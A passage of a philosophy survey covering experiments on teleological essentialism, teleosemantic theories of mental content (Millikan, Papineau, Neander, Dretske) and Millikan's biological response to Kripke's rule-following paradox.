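Some psychologists think that purpose matters well beyond artifacts. Their claim is a version of psychological essentialism, the hypothesis that people believe the members of a category have a hidden essence that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. On the usual view, people may not know what this essence is and leave it for science to identify, for instance as DNA. Rose and Nichols (2019) propose instead that people take the essence to be a purpose, a view they call teleological essentialism. If a bee comes to look like a spider, people tend to say that it is still a bee if it still makes honey and pollinates flowers, but not if it ends up spinning webs to catch insects.

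Other findings also suggest that people think in terms of purposes even where biology and physics do not. Rose and Schaffer found in 2017 that people are more inclined to say that several mice superglued together form a single whole if the cluster has a use, in this case detecting bombs. Even professional physicists show some tendency to accept explanations by purpose that do not belong in physics.

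In a second paper, *Teleological Essentialism*, Rose and Nichols (2020) extended the claim to artifacts and nonliving natural kinds. They used three standard tests for essentialist thinking, in which people hear that something has changed on the surface, changed inside, or produced offspring, and then say what kind of thing results. In a fourth study, they tested a prediction specific to their view and reported evidence that people infer purposes and then classify accordingly. Their view of artifacts is much like Kelemen and Carey's. They make a bolder claim when they say that people treat animals and minerals in the same way, though nobody designed them.

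Children's judgments also fit the view. In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues tested 40 children between the ages of four and twelve. When a bee kept its appearance but spun webs, the children were more likely to put it in another category, such as spiders. Changing its appearance had about as large an effect. With only 40 children spread over eight years of age, the study cannot show much about when the tendency begins.

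Neufeld (2021), in *Against Teleological Essentialism*, does not dispute the judgments but argues that the older theory already predicts them. If people think that something inside a bee causes it to make honey, then learning that it has begun to spin webs gives them evidence that its insides have changed. They would reclassify the bee because of that inferred change, treating its purpose as a symptom of its essence and not as the essence itself, just as a doctor treats a rash as a symptom of measles.

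To compare how much insides and purpose matter, researchers have to tell people about changes to both. *Are we Teleologically Essentialist?* (Joo and Yousif, 2022) reports that Rose and Nichols's main experiments gave the same results when repeated. In two further experiments, Joo and Yousif found that for living things, internal changes matter at least as much as changes of purpose. They concluded that purpose may be one important cue, but that it is premature to call people teleological essentialists.

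A later experiment supports the other side. Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Teleology and generics*, had people sort properties into behavioral, biological, social and teleological ones. They then described creatures to other participants, using the four clearest examples of each type, and said that one of the properties had changed. Changes to teleological properties affected classification most. In a further experiment, teleological properties also mattered more when people drew inferences from some things to others. But Neufeld's explanation requires only that people care about the hidden cause of everything else about an animal, and the clearest example of a biological property may not be one that people regard as that cause. Joo and Yousif's comparison addresses the dispute more directly. The replications have established that a change of purpose affects classification, but whether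 people treat the purpose as the essence remains unsettled.

Artifacts are a harder case for Neufeld's explanation, because most people do not believe that a teapot's material makes it a teapot. Her argument could still apply if people infer an intention. When they hear that a vessel is for watering flowers, they may conclude that somebody designed it for that and classify it by this supposed origin. Matan and Carey's participants already knew the origin, and the adults classified the objects by it even though the present use was different.

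### From verdicts to extensions

If every adult Matan and Carey tested had called the vessel a teapot, we could conclude that these adults classify it as one. We could conclude that it *is* a teapot only if the extension of *teapot* depends in some way on such verdicts, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

Some theorists claim that function fixes the reference of artifact terms much as atomic structure fixes the reference of "gold", a position that Guengoer (2023) traces in part to Putnam. If this is right, most people can be wrong about what a particular object is. Malt and Johnson's ratings would then not refute the position, because their participants may have misjudged the rubber garment. But a defender who gives this reply cannot also cite Rips's lampshade as support without an independent reason to treat untutored judgments as evidence about the extension of "lampshade"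 but not of "sweater".

On a rival view, the considered verdicts of competent speakers settle what a word applies to. The experiments are then direct evidence about the word's extension, but they leave much of it unsettled. A participant who gives a rating near 4 may think there is an answer she doesn't know, or she may think there is no answer. Only the second would be a case of Waismann's open texture, and Malt's earlier studies give some reason to suspect it. When an object is hard to classify, people are more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about an artifact than about a natural kind. They also treat a penguin as fully a bird, though an odd one, but a lamp as only sort of furniture. Participants who must choose between "teapot" and "watering can" can't answer in either of these ways, so their answers may be orderly partly because of how the question was asked.

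The functional criterion doesn't follow directly from either view. The experimenters studied the purposes of objects such as teapots and boats, and none set out to measure what *classifying* things as teapots or boats does for people. A reasonable guess is that people give weight to the original purpose because it keeps names stable. If a teapot became a watering can whenever someone took it into the garden, a request for the teapot would be hard to follow, and the name would tell a stranger little about why the thing has a lid. The criterion needs this kind of argument, but the argument must also show that people kept using the concept because it gave them stable names. Other uses of the concept favor other classifications. For example, a curator cataloging old kitchenware needs to know what its makers intended, while a gardener who wants something to pour with only needs to know whether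 it can hold and pour water.

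## How a function can give a mental representation its content

The content of a mental state is what it represents. When a gardener sees a teapot, some state of her brain has the content *there is a teapot here*, so it is true if there is a teapot and false if there isn't. Words seem to get their content from the people who interpret them, and as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016), people interpret a word by connecting it with a thought. If thoughts got their content in the same way, each would require a further thought to interpret it, and so on without end. Some mental states must therefore have content that does not depend on anyone's thoughts about them. Teleosemantic theories derive this content from functions, in most versions from selected-effect functions. If they succeed, the function that a representation acquired in the past may determine whether it correctly applies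 to something new.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

A simpler view, the crude causal theory, holds that a type of state R represents Fs if and only if an F causes every occurrence of R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who usually gets into such a state because she has seen a cat. One evening a small fox puts her into it. Most people would say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. On the crude theory, however, R cannot represent cats, because a fox has caused it. At best it represents *a cat or a small fox*, and since Joan has seen one of these, she has made no mistake. If a rolled-up sweater later causes R, the content must include that too. Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". The theory would also make novel cases trivial, since anything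 that prompted someone to apply a concept would fall under it.

A theory that counts only the causes that operate in good conditions is circular if "good" means that Joan gets it right, because it then presupposes the notion of truth it should explain. An appeal to function avoids this circle. A diseased heart has the function of pumping even though it cannot pump. Likewise, a mechanism in Joan's brain may have the function of producing R when there is a cat, even if one evening it produces R because of a fox. R is then false, because the mechanism has not done what earlier mechanisms of its type did when selection favored them. Calling this an error compares the present case with past ones, and does not imply that Joan ought to have done better.

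The appeal to function works only if the mechanism's function is to respond to cats rather than to cats and small foxes. Theorists disagree about how to find out which of these functions it has.

### What a beaver's tail splash represents

Millikan begins with how a signal is useful to those who respond to it. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. Millikan calls the first beaver the *producer* of the signal and the others its *consumers*. The producer and consumer may also be parts of one animal, as when a frog's visual system produces a state and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue consumes it. In either case, Millikan requires that natural selection or learning has fitted the two to cooperate.

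One can then work out the content of a splash in four steps:

1. Find what the consumers' response did in the past that helped such consumers survive and multiply. Beavers that dived escaped from predators.
2. Explain how the response had this effect on those occasions. This is the Normal explanation, with a capital N because it concerns the successes that kept the mechanism in existence, however rare they were.
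3. Find the circumstance that had to accompany the signal for this explanation to work. Diving helped because there was danger near the splash at the time.
4. Generalize to other signals of the same kind. A splash at place *l* and time *t* represents danger at *l* and *t*. Millikan calls such a correspondence a mapping rule.

A signal can keep its content even if it is usually false, because only the cases in which it succeeded determine that content. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose that clouds and airplanes cause most of the eagle calls. The call still means *eagle*, because it helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle. A causal theory would have trouble keeping clouds out of the content. A system with frequent false alarms may even serve the monkeys well,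 since looking up needlessly takes only a moment and missing an eagle may be fatal.

Success by luck doesn't make a signal true either. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief that there is water in the stream is still false. Such beliefs have been useful because there was water where the monkeys went to look for it, and this time the stream had none.

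In *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2009) concludes that the account does not explain the content of animal signals, because many of them lack the sort of cooperation it requires. The eye and tongue of a single frog are safer examples of cooperation, since they survive or die together.

### A dance that no bee has performed before

A honey bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The duration and direction of one part of the dance, the waggle run, vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees fly where the run indicates. For simplicity, suppose that each second of waggling represents one kilometer, and that the run's angle from the vertical equals the nectar's angle from the sun. By this rule, a run of 1.37 seconds at 52 degrees represents nectar 1.37 kilometers away at 52 degrees from the sun, even if no bee has ever danced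 that combination before.

No past success involved this particular dance. But earlier bees found nectar because their flights varied with the dances and the position of the nectar varied in the same way. The Normal explanation therefore mentions a general relation between dances and places, and this relation covers the new dance as well. Millikan thinks that sentences work similarly. If we replace "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence, it represents a situation that involves Ginger instead of Fred. (Whether past dances support this rule over others that agree with it so far is a version of Kripke's puzzle, the subject of Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*.)

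However, a new dance is a new signal, whereas a novel case is a new thing to which an old signal might apply. Suppose an experimenter puts a dish of sugar water in a field, and a bee that has found it dances in the hive. This dance is false if dances represent *nectar*, even though every bee that follows it gets fed, but true if they represent *food*. The mapping rule determines exactly which place the dance represents, but what the dance represents as being there depends on how we describe what past bees found.

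Past flights also needed air and gravity, so Millikan's account may seem to imply that dances represent these too. Several philosophers reply on her behalf that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, and gravity is the same whether or not a bee dances. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help to choose between nectar and food as the content, because both were there when the dances succeeded.

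### Theories that start from desires or from the senses

Papineau's version resembles Millikan's. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behavior B, and the consumer's function is to bring about an end E. Then R represents the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For people, the ends come from desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose desire for food, together with some belief, sends him to the fridge. The desire has the function of getting him food. Going to the fridge will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so the belief represents that there is food in the fridge.

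The example is too simple, because he also has beliefs about where the fridge is and whether he can walk there. Papineau would first work out what has to be true for whole sets of beliefs to lead to success, and then compare sets that share a member. Even then, all his beliefs might be true and the trip might still fail because of something he has no beliefs about, such as a lack of oxygen.

Papineau also discusses beliefs that serve a function by being false. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people's inflated beliefs about their own social standing have the function of making them more enterprising. He argues that these beliefs also have the function of guiding action toward whatever the person currently wants, and that only this function fixes their content. Someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize, for example, will not get the money if her belief about her standing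 is false. A defender of the functional criterion needs a similar answer for medical concepts that survived because they won patients' trust. Papineau's answer assumes that guiding action is the function that matters for truth, which is plausible for beliefs because they all guide action, even the few that also do something else.

Dretske and Neander begin with what causes a state. For Dretske, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under suitable background conditions, R's occurrence makes C certain. A state cannot indicate what isn't so, so indication alone cannot account for error. Dretske therefore identified a state's content with what it has the *function* of indicating. Millikan's account doesn't require certainty, so splashes could represent danger even if no splash had ever guaranteed it, provided that danger accompanied them often enough for the beavers to benefit.

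Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) offers a theory of sensory and perceptual representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is based on functions to respond to something, where a system responds to a thing when that thing causes a change in it. If selection favored a visual system partly because red things cause it to enter a certain state, the system has the function of responding to red by entering that state, and the state represents red. Other things may also cause the state, but then the representation is false.

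### What a frog gets wrong when it snaps at a pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the state that triggers its tongue represents. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, a summary in an online index of philosophy, the main objection to teleosemantic theories is that they cannot assign definite functions to mechanisms like the frog's, and so cannot assign definite contents to the states involved.

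The frog's state represents frog food on Millikan's theory, a flying insect on Papineau's, and a small, dark, moving thing on Neander's. Manolo Martínez argues that it represents something like *fly*, because a natural kind explains why the properties that matter to the frog so often occur together. The table compares these contents in five cases. The beetle in the table is small, dark and edible, and an experimenter tosses both pellets past the frog.

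| Content | Fly | Flying beetle | Pellet of meat | Lead pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fly* | Correct | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| *Flying insect* | Correct | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| *Frog food* | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error | Error |
| *Small, dark, moving thing* | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error |

The last column matters because a frog could be wrong even if its state represented only small, dark, moving things. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch a hand or even their own legs.

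Fodor argued that the frog's history cannot determine whether its representation means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". He assumed, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Then every past snap at a fly was also a snap at a small, dark, moving thing, so we can equally well say that snapping at flies helped past frogs or that snapping at small, dark, moving things did.

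Millikan can answer that an explanation of frogs' past success is more selective than a list of what they caught. It has to mention food, because a speck of dirt would not have fed a frog, however small and dark it was. Neander also appeals to an explanation, but hers is of how the eye works. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favored it for doing so. Selection favored eyes that responded to a certain look, because things with that look were food often enough. Each theory therefore has a definite implication for the lead pellet, but the two implications conflict.

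The conflict is partly about what contents should explain. Neander wants contents that fit the scientific study of vision, in which the visual system represents the surface features of objects before any deeper properties. Millikan's contents explain why the frog's behavior succeeds when it does. Papineau blames Neander's verdict on a general assumption in her 1995 work, that a trait of a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud has made no error. But whether the frog can make such an error is almost the same question as what its state represents, so neither Neander nor Papineau can take the answer for granted.

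Another difficulty would remain even if flies and small, dark things often occurred apart, because selection favors a trait for a whole series of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the hemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, find richer pasture in summer, and survive and reproduce more often. All these effects help spread the trait. Similarly, the frog's state helps it catch an insect, which fills its stomach, puts nutrients into its blood and eventually helps it leave offspring. The state might then represent an insect, a stomach filler, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction.

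Papineau once concluded from this that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate. He changed his mind after he came to appreciate Neander's notion of a specific function. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect for which selection favored it, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to supply oxygen, because the lungs may be at fault when oxygen runs short. Likewise, the mechanism that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue has performed its specific function once it catches an insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow or digest it. The state that guides the tongue is part of this mechanism, so Papineau takes it to represent the condition for a successful catch.

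This reply deals well with the series of effects, but it is less clear that it singles out *flying insect*. Papineau excludes specks of dirt because catching them brings no advantage. But catching an insect is advantageous because it nourishes the frog, and on his view nourishing the frog is not the specific function of the prey-catching mechanism. He could say that selection favored the catches that led to nourishment, and that these were catches of insects. But they were also catches of food, so this does not settle the case of the meat pellet.

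Nicholas Agar includes all the relevant properties in the content, which becomes *small, dark, moving frog food*. It is hard to say which properties to leave out. An infected fly did not help past frogs, and neither did a healthy one with a hungry crow nearby, so perhaps the state represents *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Neander argued that Millikan's theory has this unwelcome result. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of matching such a detailed condition only if it were sensitive to signs of that condition, and there are no such signs. But the light that reaches a frog's eye carries no direct sign of nutritional value either. If being small, dark and moving counts as a sign of food because such things are usually food, it may count as a sign of uninfected food for the same reason.

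Others accept that the frog's state has no single content. Dennett, who took this view of the drinks machine in Panama, sees no problem with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman (2021) compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and sees good reasons to think that human beliefs and desires are free of it. The table partly supports the comparison, because a fly is correct and a hand is an error in every row. But anybody would need to consult the function only for the cases in between, which include the beetle and the meat pellet.

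### Why bacteria swim toward a magnet

So far, the question has been which property of a thing the frog's state represents. A second question is why the state represents that thing rather than something on the causal path between it and the brain, such as the image on the retina. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson distinguishes the two questions and calls the second the distality problem.

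Dretske gave the example of ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which respond to the earth's magnetic field and direct them down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. If the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly, even though the bacteria die. The history of selection does not settle which function they have, because the magnets indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

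The same problem arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at some distance rather than a pattern on her own retina, or she would not walk over to sit on it. The problem would therefore remain even if bacteria represented nothing. Tyler Burge holds that attributing representations to organisms this simple explains nothing.

On Millikan's account, the problem is fairly easy to solve. Retinal images do not feed frogs, so the explanation of their past success has to mention something out in the world. Neander's theory begins with causes and therefore needs an extra condition. On her view, R represents a distant cause C, and not a nearer cause Q, if:

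1. selection favored the system for producing R in response to C;
2. insofar as selection also favored it for producing R in response to Q, this was because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

A toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to retinal images, not the other way around.

In 2018 Peter Schulte described an imaginary case in which this condition implies that a visual state represents something too far removed from what the animal sees. An insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads, which need potassium, have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, so under this condition its state represents a potassium-rich snack. Neander could exclude the nutritional value of a fly because the frog's visual system is not causally sensitive to it. She wants visual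 states to represent surface features, but she cannot exclude potassium in the same way, because it causes the color that the toad sees.

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which allow an animal to keep track of a stable feature while its sensory input varies. As a tennis ball comes toward you, it seems to stay roughly the same size, although its image on your retina grows. Many different retinal images can produce the same state, so the ball's actual size is the only single thing that normally produces it. Schulte requires the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, normal cause, which rules out a long list of images joined by "or". If several equally natural causes remain, as with redness and potassium, he chooses the most immediate one.

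Garson prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. He imagines a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Either sign puts the rat into the same state, so the state represents neither sign in particular. It might still represent *the sight or the sound*. But if the rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, then no finite list of signs stays correct over time, although what they are signs of stays the same.

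Garson objects that constancy mechanisms are only one way for many inputs to produce the same state, and that Schulte's argument for requiring them is the same one Dretske gave for a more general condition. He thinks the ban on disjunctive contents gives the right result but is ad hoc. He also denies that the potassium case concerns distance, since redness and potassium-richness are two properties of the same insect. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and that the alternative faces two fundamental problems, one empirical and one about response functions that change.

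Garson had already tried to account for change by saying that the function of the rat's mechanism was always to respond to whatever signs the rat's learning adds, rather than to a particular list. But "whatever signs learning has added" also describes a near cause, and this description remains correct as the rat learns. Garson could answer that selection favored learning new signs only as a means of detecting snakes. This is plausible, but it relies on Neander's condition. Dretske's solution also seems to deny definite contents to innate perceptual states, while Schulte's does not, as long as a constancy mechanism can be innate.

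### Creatures that climb hills to see red

People are unsure what the content is in the cases of the frog and the bacteria. In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a case where most people feel sure, but Millikan's theory gives a different answer. The kimu are simple, color-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them in the valley at dawn. Then a mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that responds to red by producing a brain state B, which the kimu enjoys. Every morning it climbs the nearest hill to see the red sunrise and so avoids the snorf, which is the only reason the mutation spreads.

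Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. On Millikan's account, however, B represents a place free of snorf, because the absence of snorf helped the kimu and red things as such never did. Pietroski suggests a test in which someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf. The kimu will eagerly join the crowd. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one in front of them.

The flag is a novel case for B. On the past occasions that mattered, redness and safety went together, but the flag is red without being safe. B is false of the flag if it represents safety, which made it useful, and true if it represents redness, which the kimu can detect.

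Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. She says we should distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it, because otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But wanting to see a red sunrise seems reason enough to climb a hill. Neander's theory implies, as Pietroski holds, that the state represents red, because the mechanism's function is to respond to red.

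Papineau argues that Pietroski's story is incomplete. If B does nothing except send the kimu away from the snorf, it is natural enough to say that B represents a snorf-free place. But readers probably imagine a general visual system, which could also help the kimu to find apples or avoid blood. B's content would then have to be a condition under which all those activities succeed, which might well be the presence of something red. Papineau's reply seems better than Price's because it makes the answer depend on what else B does, which someone could investigate. It may even allow for a desire to see red, whose specific function could be to bring the kimu to something red. Such a desire would not have failed if there were snorf around the flag.

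### From signals to learned concepts

A person's concept *cat* guides many kinds of response, whereas a frog's state guides only one, and Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests that this makes the concept's content more definite. Suppose someone uses the concept to buy the right food, warn a guest with an allergy and protect her goldfish. If the concept represented small, furry things in general, it would lead her to buy cat food for a rabbit.

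People also acquire most of their concepts by learning, so the relevant successes may occur within one person's lifetime. Millikan thinks that people have innate mechanisms for learning to recognize certain kinds of things, such as individual faces or species of animal. When one of these mechanisms learns to recognize cats, it derives from its general function the more specific function of recognizing that species. The concept's extension is the species, whatever the person believes about it. A child who thinks that all cats are female still has a concept that applies to tomcats. On this view, Waismann's giant animal is a cat if it belongs to the species, and past use settled more than he thought. But the answer depends on whether the mechanism is tuned to species. A child who has met only house cats could instead have learned to recognize the larger family that includes lions, and all her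 successes with the concept so far would fit that too.

People also form desires that nobody has had before. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Selection cannot have favored this desire, because it is new. Papineau could say that its concepts gained their content from their roles in more basic beliefs and desires, and that people can recombine them. The bees' rule similarly covers new combinations of length and direction. This reply explains the content of new thoughts made of old concepts, but it requires those concepts to have content already.

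It is hard to see where some concepts could get that content. The encyclopedia presents this as the weightiest objection to teleosemantics, but adds that no rival naturalistic theory has yet made clear how people think about democracy or quarks either. Quarks are everywhere, so thoughts about them cannot have been useful by occurring when quarks were present and not when they were absent. Tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it, so Neander's theory cannot simply extend from perception to all concepts.

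Learning from other people raises a further difficulty. Suppose a merchant's clerk learned the concept *signature* because his employer praised him for filing letters correctly and scolded him for mistakes. Each time he succeeded, his employer believed the letter was signed. If his concept represents whatever led to praise, it applies to a forgery that deceives the employer. To count applying it to the forgery as an error, a teleosemantic theory has to appeal to what made the concept useful to his employer and the other merchants, not just to the clerk's own rewards.

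## The biological answer to the rule-following paradox

The merchant's clerk also has to learn to add. His employer checks a few hundred of his sums, and from then on he does sums he has never done before. Each is a novel case for his concept *plus*, but hardly anyone would compare it to Waismann's giant cat, because most people think that what the clerk already means by "plus" settles the answer. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what fact about a person could settle it. Millikan answered in 1990 that the fact is a biological function. If she is right, past success can determine how a concept applies to infinitely many cases that nobody has met.

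Suppose the clerk has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant *quus*, a function with this definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If he meant quus, he should answer 5 to go on as before. All his past sums fit both functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants him complete knowledge of his past mind and behavior, and asks which of these facts made it true that he meant plus. He might recall an instruction he gave himself, such as "count both heaps together", but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke thought her suggestion crazy but found no fact that rules it out, and the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word.

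### Why dispositions are not enough

An obvious reply is that the clerk meant plus because he was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke raised three objections to this, one of them about what the clerk *ought* to answer.

Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the clerk would die before he finished reading them. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers inaccessible. A function that agrees with plus up to some inaccessible number and has the value 5 after that fits the clerk's dispositions just as well as plus does.

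The other problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a strange function for which 28 is the correct answer, and she has made no mistake.

Simon Blackburn answered the objection about finitude by arguing that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone got it there. Perhaps the clerk is disposed in the same way to give the sums of inaccessible numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian replies that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas the clerk might need a brain the size of the universe to give those sums. With such a brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say he has the potential to be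 world champion as he is.

In 2020, Jared Warren proposed counting only the stable dispositions a person has when sober, rested and clear-headed. The encyclopedia's objection is that someone who meant a function like quus, but regularly made the mistake of answering with the sum, would have the same dispositions as someone who meant addition. Warren could deny that such a person is possible, since on his account meaning consists in these dispositions. This reply seems fair for sums that people can do, but it does not help with inaccessible numbers.

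### Millikan's argument

Millikan agrees with Kripke that dispositions cannot do the job. Her own argument has roughly these steps:

1. To mean addition by "plus" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition. A wrong answer is one that fails this purpose.
2. Some purposes are unexpressed, which means that the person does not represent them. A represented purpose guides someone only if they take the representation in a certain way. If taking it that way always required another represented purpose, there would be no end to them.
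3. Unexpressed purposes are biological, like the purpose of a heart.
4. A biological purpose is a selected-effect function, so whatever explains past successes determines it.
5. A rule with an idle exception does not explain past successes, even if it fits them all.
6. A mechanism for learning can give an individual new purposes that depend on its own experience.
7. Therefore evolution and training together determine what a person means by "plus", whatever that person is disposed to answer.

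The claim that meaning is a kind of purpose has to be restricted to people who are trying to answer truly, because a bored clerk who answers 126 on purpose still means plus. Millikan makes this small restriction when she discusses sincere assertion.

Some philosophers, including John McDowell, deny that a person's understanding of a word needs any interpretation. If they are right, Millikan's regress never begins, and biology isn't needed to stop it. They still have to explain how understanding a rule guides anyone, though McDowell thinks it is a confusion to demand an explanation in more basic terms.

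Millikan defends the step from unexpressed purposes to biological ones by asking what the systems behind human intentions could have evolved for, if not for forming and carrying out intentions. If intentions were not a kind of biological purpose, she argues, forming and carrying them out would be an accidental by-product of those systems. This is persuasive about intending in general but less so about long addition, which our ancestors did not do for most of their history, so much of the argument depends on what she says about learning. She also has to accept that Swampman, Davidson's double without a history, means nothing by "plus".

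### The hoverfly and its idle exception

Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females. A male does not turn toward the female and track her. He turns away from her image and accelerates in a straight line that should meet her path. A simple rule is enough for this because females are all about the same size, so that he first sees them at about 0.7 meters, and they cruise at about 8 meters per second. He himself accelerates at 30 to 35 meters per second squared. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whose work Millikan uses, he conforms to this rule:

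turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle measures how far the image is from the center of his retina. If the image is at 60 degrees and moves at 100 degrees per second, the turn is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, where the minus sign indicates the direction. (Adding 180 instead gives 230, which leaves him facing the same way.) He presumably does not calculate this or represent the rule.

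Millikan calls it a *proximal* rule because it concerns what happens at the male fly's retina. By following it he can also follow a *distal* rule, about the world beyond him: "If you see a female, catch it." Both rules are biological purposes of his, because males that conformed to them left offspring with the same mechanism. He is also disposed to chase pebbles and distant birds, so "Chase anything that takes up about half a degree of your retina" describes his behavior better than the distal rule does. But it isn't one of his purposes, because chasing birds never helped any male to reproduce. A blind male has no disposition to follow either the proximal or distal rule, but both are still his purposes.

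The difference between proximal and distal rules helps with Smith's case. Male houseflies also catch females, but they do it by tracking, so they follow the same distal rule by a different proximal one. People likewise add with columns of figures, an abacus or their fingers. If meaning plus is having the distal purpose of arriving at the sum, then Smith has this purpose and her method fails to achieve it. If meaning plus is only treating numerals in a certain way, her method might just follow a different rule. *Response to Kripke* (2020), a handout for a philosophy course, classifies meaning plus as proximal, which would weaken Millikan's answer to the problem of error. The distal reading fits better with her account of truth. On that account, Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could speak the same English as other people although she checked her sentences by different means. Chemero wrote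 in a 1994 review, *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, that Millikan's paper had convinced him that a naturalist can hold that truth is correspondence to the world, which he had thought impossible.

Suppose that no male has ever seen a female whose image moved clockwise at 500 to 510 degrees per second. Millikan's "quoverfly" rule is the same as the hoverfly rule, except that the male should do nothing when an image moves in that way. If an image appears at 60 degrees and moves clockwise at 505 degrees per second, the hoverfly rule requires a turn of 170.5 degrees and the quoverfly rule requires him to stay where he is. Both rules fit every successful past chase.

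Millikan denies that the fly's purpose is to conform to the quoverfly rule, because conforming to it is not why males caught females. We can explain their success equally well without the exception. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red.

She adds a harder version, in which the mechanism has a blind spot and no normal hoverfly can respond to images in that range. All their dispositions now fit the quoverfly rule. She says that following this rule is still not their purpose, because staying put in the blind spot never helped any of them reproduce. A dispositional theory could not give this verdict. But someone may doubt the verdict if they agree with Neander that selection cannot favor a visual system for detecting what it is not sensitive to. On that view, the blind spot limits what the mechanism is for, and a fly that stays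 put there has not failed at anything.

### How a rat acquires a purpose that no rat had before

Flies inherit their rule, but people learn to add. Millikan's example of a learned purpose comes from John Garcia's studies of rats. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something later avoids whatever tastes the same. It does not avoid food that only looks the same, or the nesting material it was carrying before it fell ill. The rat therefore seems to have an inborn mechanism whose function is to make it conform to a proximal rule. She derives a new purpose from this rule as follows:

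1. If illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again.
2. This rat ate soap and then fell ill.
3. Therefore this rat should not eat anything that tastes like soap.

The rat has this purpose even if no other rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap. Its mechanism exists because of what other rats avoided, and its own experience determines what it is supposed to avoid. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan makes the same point about calluses. A violinist has them on the fingertips of her left hand, and her identical twin, who plays the clarinet, has one on the thumb. The calluses protect different places, but each has the function of protecting the tissue just under it, as their ancestors' calluses did. A function that looks new is an old one if we describe it by its relation to the individual's circumstances.

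A derived purpose need not be good for the animal. The rat may have caught an infection that had nothing to do with the soap. If it ate corn before falling ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, even if there is nothing else to eat and it will starve. The purpose also need not be anything we would call natural. A circus poodle riding a bicycle is fulfilling one of its biological purposes, because it rides to get its dinner, and the mechanisms by which it learned to ride helped its ancestors get food.

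Millikan supposes that people have a finite number of inborn "*Homo sapiens* rules", some of which govern how we form concepts. Together with ordinary training in arithmetic, these rules give the clerk the purpose of following some rule when he meets "plus". Other people with the same inborn rules and the same sort of training will have the same purpose. Millikan must then show that the rule is plus.

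### Whether some rules are simpler than others

Yablo (2011), in *Naturalistic Reduction*, remarks that Millikan's answer depends on strong claims about what really explains reproductive success, and asks why the quoverfly rule doesn't explain it. Millikan replies that the rule has an unnecessary exception. But whether a rule has an exception depends partly on the language we state it in.

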